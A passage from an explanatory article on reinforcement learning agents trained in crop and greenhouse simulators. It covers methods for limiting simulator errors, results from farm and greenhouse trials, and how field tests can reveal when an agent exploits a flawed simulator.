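Another form of pessimism penalizes the agent for moving away from the data. In the irrigation example, suppose the developer subtracts 5 kg of grain for every millimeter above 300, the edge of the calibration data. The optimizer then stops at 300 mm, as it did under a hard limit there, and the farmer loses only 67 kg. The penalty works even if every available model omits waterlogging, because it depends on distance from the data rather than disagreement among the models. But if the soil drains freely and the simulator was right, stopping at 300 mm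 loses 400 kg.

Setting such a penalty is harder for a whole season's schedule than for a single number, because a schedule may use ordinary amounts of water and nitrogen but combine them at unusual times. If the penalty is too strong, the agent will copy conventional management or, like one of the simulated robots Singh trained, learn to stop immediately because that scores best.

### Improving the simulator where policies expose its errors

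All the methods for training an agent described so far accept the simulator's errors and try to limit the damage. Dann and colleagues instead correct the errors that a policy could exploit. They describe this as a game in which one player chooses a simulator and the other looks for the policy whose value the simulator predicts worst:

min over simulators of [max over policies of |true value − simulated value|].

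Searching all policies would be too slow, so the program looks for errors in single steps. A neural network called a critic learns to distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones. A data-collecting agent earns reward for reaching situations where real and simulated outcomes differ most. The program adds the new measurements to its data, retrains the simulator and repeats. Dann and colleagues prove that if values change smoothly with the state, the error in any policy's value is at most a constant times the highest total reward the data-collecting agent could earn.

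The first tests of the method used the five control tasks in which the original data underrepresented difficult regions. The method reduced errors in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with standard fitting. For the pendulum, the error in difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The new method had an advantage in this comparison because it could collect additional data, while the standard simulators used only the original data.

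In a second, fairer experiment, both methods collected a million steps of data, but the standard one used an agent that sought ordinary reward. The researchers then trained new policies using only the finished simulators. Policies from the new method came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks, while those from the standard method failed on three. The "real" system in these tests was itself a physics simulator, so collecting data was easy.

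Collecting a million daily observations of a crop would take 6,250 seasons of 160 days. Researchers could still apply the idea on a small scale by running a few field plots under the practices that a trained agent favors. In the irrigation example, a single plot at 500 mm would expose the error by yielding 8,500 kg instead of the predicted 10,500 kg.

The new measurement helps even if nobody adds waterlogging to the equations. Suppose the developer refits the simulator's curve so that it passes through the true yields at 0, 300 and 500 mm:

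simulated yield = 8,000 + 16 × I − 0.03 × I²

The refitted simulator's yield curve peaks at 267 mm, where the true yield is 9,956 kg. That is 211 kg below the best possible yield; before refitting, the shortfall was 1,667 kg. The refitted simulator is less accurate for ordinary practice and overstates the yield at 150 mm by 450 kg. As with the pendulum, a simulator can become less accurate on average but more useful for choosing an action.

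### Training with unreliable sensors

Some studies of crop agents use "robust" in a different sense, to mean that a policy copes well with wrong or missing sensor readings. These studies change the information the agent receives but not the equations of the simulated crop.

*CROPS* (Wu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent in DSSAT while randomly hiding up to 12 of its 25 readings. The agent, built on a small language model, learned to estimate the hidden readings as well as to choose fertilizer and water. When the researchers later added errors of up to 2 °C to the temperature readings, the agent's profit on Florida maize fell by 9.7 percent, compared with 13.9 percent for the imitation policy that Tao and colleagues had trained. With errors in five kinds of readings at once, the losses were 12.1 and 15.8 percent.

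Hiding readings could increase the agent's dependence on the simulator. The agent has to estimate a missing soil reading from the weather and the state of the crop, using relationships it learned in DSSAT. If those relationships are wrong, its estimates in a real field will be wrong too. Wu and colleagues mention randomizing the crop model's parameters as a way to address its errors, but leave this to future work.

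Yang (2026) trained an agent with accurate readings for 800 simulated seasons and then gradually added errors to them (*Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection*). With errors in both temperature and rainfall, the agent's score fell by 5.6 percent, compared with 20.0 percent for a standard agent.

The cause of this improvement is unclear. The new agent also used a language model and a different exploration method, and the paper reports the same score, 1,120.49, for the agent without the gradual schedule and the agent without the exploration method. It also reports the same score, 1,178.84, for two different comparison methods. Yang reports that introducing errors from the start prevented three of five training runs from reaching a stable policy, but the paper gives this proportion as 23 percent instead of 60 percent. Five runs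 are weak evidence in any case.

Training an agent to handle sensor errors would not prevent the overwatering in the irrigation example. Even an agent that copes perfectly with a faulty moisture probe would still aim for 500 mm, because the simulator rewards that amount.

### Matching the method to the error

None of these methods can add a term that is missing from the reward, such as a penalty for leaching. Dann and colleagues propose also using their game to improve rewards learned from people's judgments, but in the crop studies the developers wrote the reward as a formula.

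In the table, a structural error is one that at least one available model avoids, and a shared error is one that all of them have.

| Method | Parameter error | Structural error | Shared error | Reward omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of several models | Reduces it | Reduces it if enough models are right | No help | No help |
| Worst case or disagreement penalty | Helps, at some cost in yield | Helps if one model is right | No help | No help |
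| Machine learning on measured emissions | Helps under measured conditions | Helps under measured conditions | Helps under measured conditions | No help, but can make an added penalty more accurate |
| Domain randomization, with or without the stopping rule | Helps if the range includes the true values | No help | No help | No help |
| Robust decision process | Helps within the chosen set | Helps only if the set allows for it | Helps only if the set allows for it | No help |
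| Penalty for leaving the data | Helps outside the data | Helps outside the data | Helps outside the data | No help |
| Policy-aware simulator learning | Helps, with new measurements | Helps, with new measurements | Helps, with new measurements | No help |
| Sensor-noise training | No help | No help | No help | No help |

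## What tests on real farms and in greenhouses show

Agents trained in crop simulators have rarely managed real crops. In 2025, two pilot projects gave working farms advice from such agents. Greenhouse researchers have gone further and let automated controllers manage whole crops, so the best comparisons of predicted and actual harvests are for cucumbers and tomatoes.

### Two farm pilots

*Interoperable agricultural digital twins with reinforcement learning intelligence*, by Kallenberg, Baja and colleagues, describes both pilots. Each combined an agent with a digital twin, a simulation of a particular field that the operators keep updating with measurements from that field. One agent recommended nitrogen for winter wheat, and the other fungicide for apple scab.

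The wheat pilot covered 90 hectares in Lithuania, divided into 24 subfields by soil. The agent had trained in WOFOST with a reward for nitrogen use efficiency. It could recommend two applications a season, which the farmer had to approve. Overall, it recommended 40 kg of nitrogen per hectare in early March and 70 kg in early April. Local agronomists recommended the same total, split into 30 kg and 80 kg and applied at slightly different times.

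The apple pilot took place in a 130-hectare orchard in Spain. The agent recommended seven sprays, the same number as the orchard manager's standard practice, with a slightly higher total dose. A camera on a tractor was also used to look for symptoms. Either the camera or the agent could trigger a spray, so a healthy orchard would not show that the agent's advice alone was enough.

Kallenberg and colleagues report no measured yields, disease levels or nitrogen losses. They estimated that the wheat would develop similarly under both plans and that the agent's sprays would slightly reduce the risk of infection, but these estimates come from the same models the agents trained in. The pilots show that such a system can deliver sensible recommendations on a farm, but they hardly test the simulator because the advice stayed so close to ordinary practice.

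The reported wheat doses are also totals for the whole area. Baja and colleagues' efficiency agent adapted poorly to unfamiliar soil textures in simulation, so doses for each subfield would have been more informative.

### Updating the simulator during the season

Kallenberg and colleagues list three ways to bring field observations into a crop model. Forcing replaces a simulated value with the observed one. Updating combines the two, so if the simulated leaf area index is 4, the observed one is 3 and both get equal weight, the model continues from 3.5. Recalibration changes the model's parameters so that its results fit the observations better.

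In the wheat pilot, a program recalibrated the model by comparing the simulated leaf area and growth stages with observations and adjusting four parameters within plausible limits. Two set the warmth the crop needs before and after flowering, and the other two set its initial weight and the life span of its leaves.

The agent had learned its policy before the season. Recalibration gave it a more accurate estimate of the crop's state but did not change how it responded to that state. For example, an agent trained in a simulator that did not model waterlogging would not learn to irrigate less from a better estimate of leaf area.

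Like calibration to past records, recalibration can hide an error elsewhere in the model. If a nitrogen shortage makes the real leaves die early but the model overstates the soil's nitrogen supply, the program might shorten the life span of the simulated leaves instead of correcting the nitrogen supply. The model would then still wrongly predict that the crop needs no more fertilizer.

The system in *IGrow* (2021) also revises the management plan. It recalibrates a neural-network simulator with new crop data, then uses the updated simulator to search for a better plan. In a pilot in real tomato greenhouses, it produced 10.15 percent more yield and 92.70 percent more net profit than planting experts. This comparison tests the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from updating.

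### Predicted and harvested cucumbers

The Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge is a competition run by Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands. In the first round, in 2018, five teams used AI to control cucumber crops remotely, each in its own 96-square-meter compartment, and Dutch growers managed a sixth. Real training data were scarce, so the organizers gave the teams simulated data from a greenhouse climate model and a cucumber model.

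In *Remote control of greenhouse cucumber production with artificial intelligence*, Elings, Righini and colleagues (2020) later ran the same two models with the planting, pruning, lighting and climate settings each team had actually used. They excluded one team that had technical and irrigation problems. The table compares the simulated and real harvests.

| Compartment | Stems per m² | Simulated harvest (kg/m²) | Real harvest (kg/m²) | Overstatement |
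|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growers | 2.5 | 34.5 | 34.6 | −0.3% |
| iGrow | 2.6 | 36.0 | 34.3 | 5.0% |
| Croperators | 3.2 | 37.9 | 35.4 | 7.1% |
| Sonoma | 3.3 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 6.2% |
| AiCU | 3.6 | 32.0 | 29.5 | 8.5% |

These errors are small compared with those of many field crop models, and the winning team, Sonoma, did harvest the most. But the simulator overstated the harvests of all four AI teams and not the growers' harvest. It put iGrow 1.5 kg ahead of the growers, when the team finished 0.3 kg behind.

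Exploitation would produce this pattern. The overstatement also tended to be larger in compartments with more stems, so the model may overestimate the yield of crowded plants. However, each strategy had only one compartment, and the four overstatements are similar, at 1.7 to 2.5 kg, so an unusually good result in the growers' compartment could also explain the contrast. The simulator assumes enough water and nutrients and no pests or diseases, so a problem with any of these could have reduced the real harvests.

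### An agent that expected more from its lamps

In a later trial, a reinforcement learning agent controlled the climate in a real greenhouse. Dieleman, Petropoulou and colleagues report in *AGROS* that cucumbers grew from January to May 2023 in three compartments, controlled by experts, a digital twin and the agent, respectively. The agent had trained entirely in simulation. It took over after three weeks and controlled heating, lighting, screens and carbon dioxide, but not irrigation or fruit pruning. Its crop was healthy and productive, but the experts earned the highest profit.

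The experts' crop used light most efficiently, producing 24.5 grams of cucumbers per mole of light, compared with 22.2 grams for the agent's crop and 20.1 for the digital twin's. A presentation on the trial by Dieleman, Elings and colleagues, *Autonomous greenhouse climate and crop control in high wire cucumber*, shows how this efficiency affects the return on lighting. At peak electricity prices, a mole of lamplight cost 4.4 cents. It would produce cucumbers worth 4.3 cents at 25 grams per mole, but only 3.6 cents at 21 grams.

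The agent had trained on simulated crops that used light very efficiently, so it ran the lamps for many hours. Its real crop produced 22.2 grams per mole of light, which made each mole worth about 3.8 cents. If extra light was as productive as the average, running the lamps at peak electricity prices lost about 0.6 cents per mole.

The agent's prediction was plausible, since the experts' crop came close to 25 grams. Something about the automated compartments seems to have lowered their efficiency. Temperature and light varied more from day to day in both than in the experts' compartment, which Dieleman and colleagues suggest as a possible cause. Both controllers relied on simulated cucumbers. If the simulator understates the harm from such variation, the controllers may have allowed it because it did little harm in simulation, which would be simulator exploitation in a real crop.

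The trial can't confirm this, because the compartments also differed in fruit pruning and irrigation. The agent also received no measurements of the plants, so it could not detect that they were using light less efficiently than expected. A direct test would be to grow two crops with the same pruning, irrigation and total light, and vary the temperature more in one.

The experts' forecast was further off than the simulator's had been in 2018. They predicted 94 cucumbers per square meter but harvested 119.5, mainly because they left more fruit on the plants during the last weeks. Elings and colleagues used the actual settings in their simulations because a forecast can fail when people change the plan.

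The researchers ran a similar three-way trial in early 2026. Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS II* reports that the digital twin controlled climate and water effectively and that the growers' production matched their plan, but gives no result for the AI algorithm. In the next trial, in 2027, growers will remain in control with support from a digital twin.

### What the tomato trials left out

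In the second Challenge, which ended in 2020, all five teams earned more from cherry tomatoes than the growers did. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) reports net profits of €3.19 to €6.86 per square meter for the teams and €3.10 for the growers. Three of the five teams made less than €0.50 per square meter more than the growers. Every team kept people involved in its decisions, so these results do not show what an agent would achieve alone.

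After calibration, the simulator matched most of the tomato harvest but missed a burst of production in the last two weeks, after workers had cut off the tops of the plants. Hemming and colleagues attribute this to how the model divides growth among a plant's organs, which doesn't adequately describe a plant without its top. This structural error understates yield, so it is more likely to make an agent miss a good practice than adopt a harmful one.

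The fourth Challenge, in 2024, came closer to full autonomy. Six algorithms grew dwarf tomatoes, and the teams could not change their software after the first two weeks. They had prepared with a simulator and data from one earlier crop. According to *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (2025), all six made a profit but harvested 5 to 11 days after the most profitable date. The delay may have had causes other than the simulator. A crop with too little ripe fruit was worth nothing, so waiting was safer than harvesting early, and the overhead camera could not see the lower fruit well.

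The winning algorithm earned almost twice as much as the runner-up, largely by keeping the plants close together. The plants grew thin and tangled, and workers found them hard to move, but this did not lower the algorithm's score, which counted the value of the ripe fruit and a fixed list of costs. The fault here was an incomplete objective, which also left out crop health. The algorithms also received no information about pests, and one team, worried about whiteflies, had to intervene to harvest earlier.

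### How greenhouses differ from fields

A greenhouse controller can regulate temperature, humidity, water and carbon dioxide, and add light. Cucumber growers can see the effect of a new setting in the harvest within one or two weeks, whereas a wheat farmer gets one harvest a year. Greenhouse trials are still slow enough that *Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (2021) tested its agent in a separate commercial simulator instead.

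The cucumbers and cherry tomatoes grew in rockwool and received nutrients in their irrigation water, so we can learn little from these trials about the equations for soil nitrogen, waterlogging and leaching that matter for field agents. Drainage is also much easier to measure in a greenhouse. One tomato team supplied 533 liters of water per square meter. The crop took up 334 liters, and the other 199 drained into gutters for reuse. In a field, that water could have carried nitrate toward groundwater undetected.

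### Locating the most profitable nitrogen rate

Field trials can test nitrogen advice directly. Agronomists apply different doses to neighboring plots, fit a curve to the yields and find the dose at which the last kilogram of nitrogen just pays for itself. They can then measure how far a recommendation was from that dose.

CSA News' *Smarter nitrogen decisions for winter wheat* (2025) summarizes a comparison of five methods for recommending nitrogen doses in eastern Nebraska, covering nine site-years (a site-year is one season at one site). Methods that used sensor readings from the growing crop were up to three times as accurate as fixed formulas. The best of these sensor-based methods came within 29 kg per hectare of the most profitable dose. None of the five was a process-based crop model, so crop agents would have to match this result.

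An error of 29 kg may cost the farmer little. In the worked example from the discussion of rewards, profit was highest at 175 kg of nitrogen. Applying 204 kg lowers profit by about $13 per hectare, less than 1 percent, but raises leaching from 30.6 to 41.6 kg. A field comparison of profits would probably miss this error, even though it increases leaching by more than a third.

The best nitrogen dose also changes from year to year in the same field, because weather affects both the crop's demand and the soil's supply. *Addressing nitrogen fertilizer uncertainties in corn production*, by Koppes, describes a Purdue-led study of this uncertainty, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, that used trials in eight Corn Belt states from 2014 to 2016. The researchers estimated that reducing nitrogen by 12 to 16 percent could bring air and water quality benefits worth $230 million to $350 million.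 This figure is a statistical estimate, not a measured reduction in pollution.

Missing the best dose in one season doesn't prove that an agent gave bad advice, because the weather that determined the best dose may have come after the farmer had to decide. A fairer test compares the agent over many site-years with other methods that had the same information.

### What a field test can detect

To find out whether a simulator overrates an agent's plan, researchers should record

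shortfall = simulated yield − harvested yield.

Researchers should rerun the simulator after harvest with the season's actual weather and management. Suppose the simulator first predicted 10,000 kg per hectare in average weather, but a drought came and the farmer harvested 8,500 kg. If the rerun predicts 8,700 kg, the drought explains 1,300 kg of the difference and leaves 200 kg unexplained.

Researchers also need to measure the shortfall for an ordinary plan on neighboring plots. In the 2018 cucumber trial, Sonoma's yield was 2.4 kg per square meter below the simulated figure, while the growers' yield was 0.1 kg above theirs. The simulator therefore overstated Sonoma's lead over the growers by 2.5 kg, or 38 percent of the 6.6 kg lead it had calculated.

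One or two seasons of trials are rarely enough to distinguish a simulator's bias toward an agent from chance. Suppose the simulator overstates the agent's advantage by 500 kg per hectare on average, but the measured overstatement varies between seasons with a standard deviation of 800 kg. After two seasons, the standard error of the average is 566 kg, which is larger than the bias. After 16 seasons, it is 200 kg. Using 16 sites in one year would be faster, but the same wet spring could affect them all, so their results might not be independent.

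The trial must also include the conditions in which the simulator is wrong. A trial of early soybeans in a year without a late freeze, for example, would not reveal an error in simulated frost damage.

Yield measurements alone will not reveal pollution. In a separate greenhouse experiment, Dieleman and colleagues gave some chrysanthemums 25 percent less water than others. Stem length and fresh weight did not differ significantly, but the smaller amount of water prevented drainage. The researchers detected this by collecting the drain water from every table. In an open field, they would have to sample the water below the roots and keep doing so through the winter after harvest.
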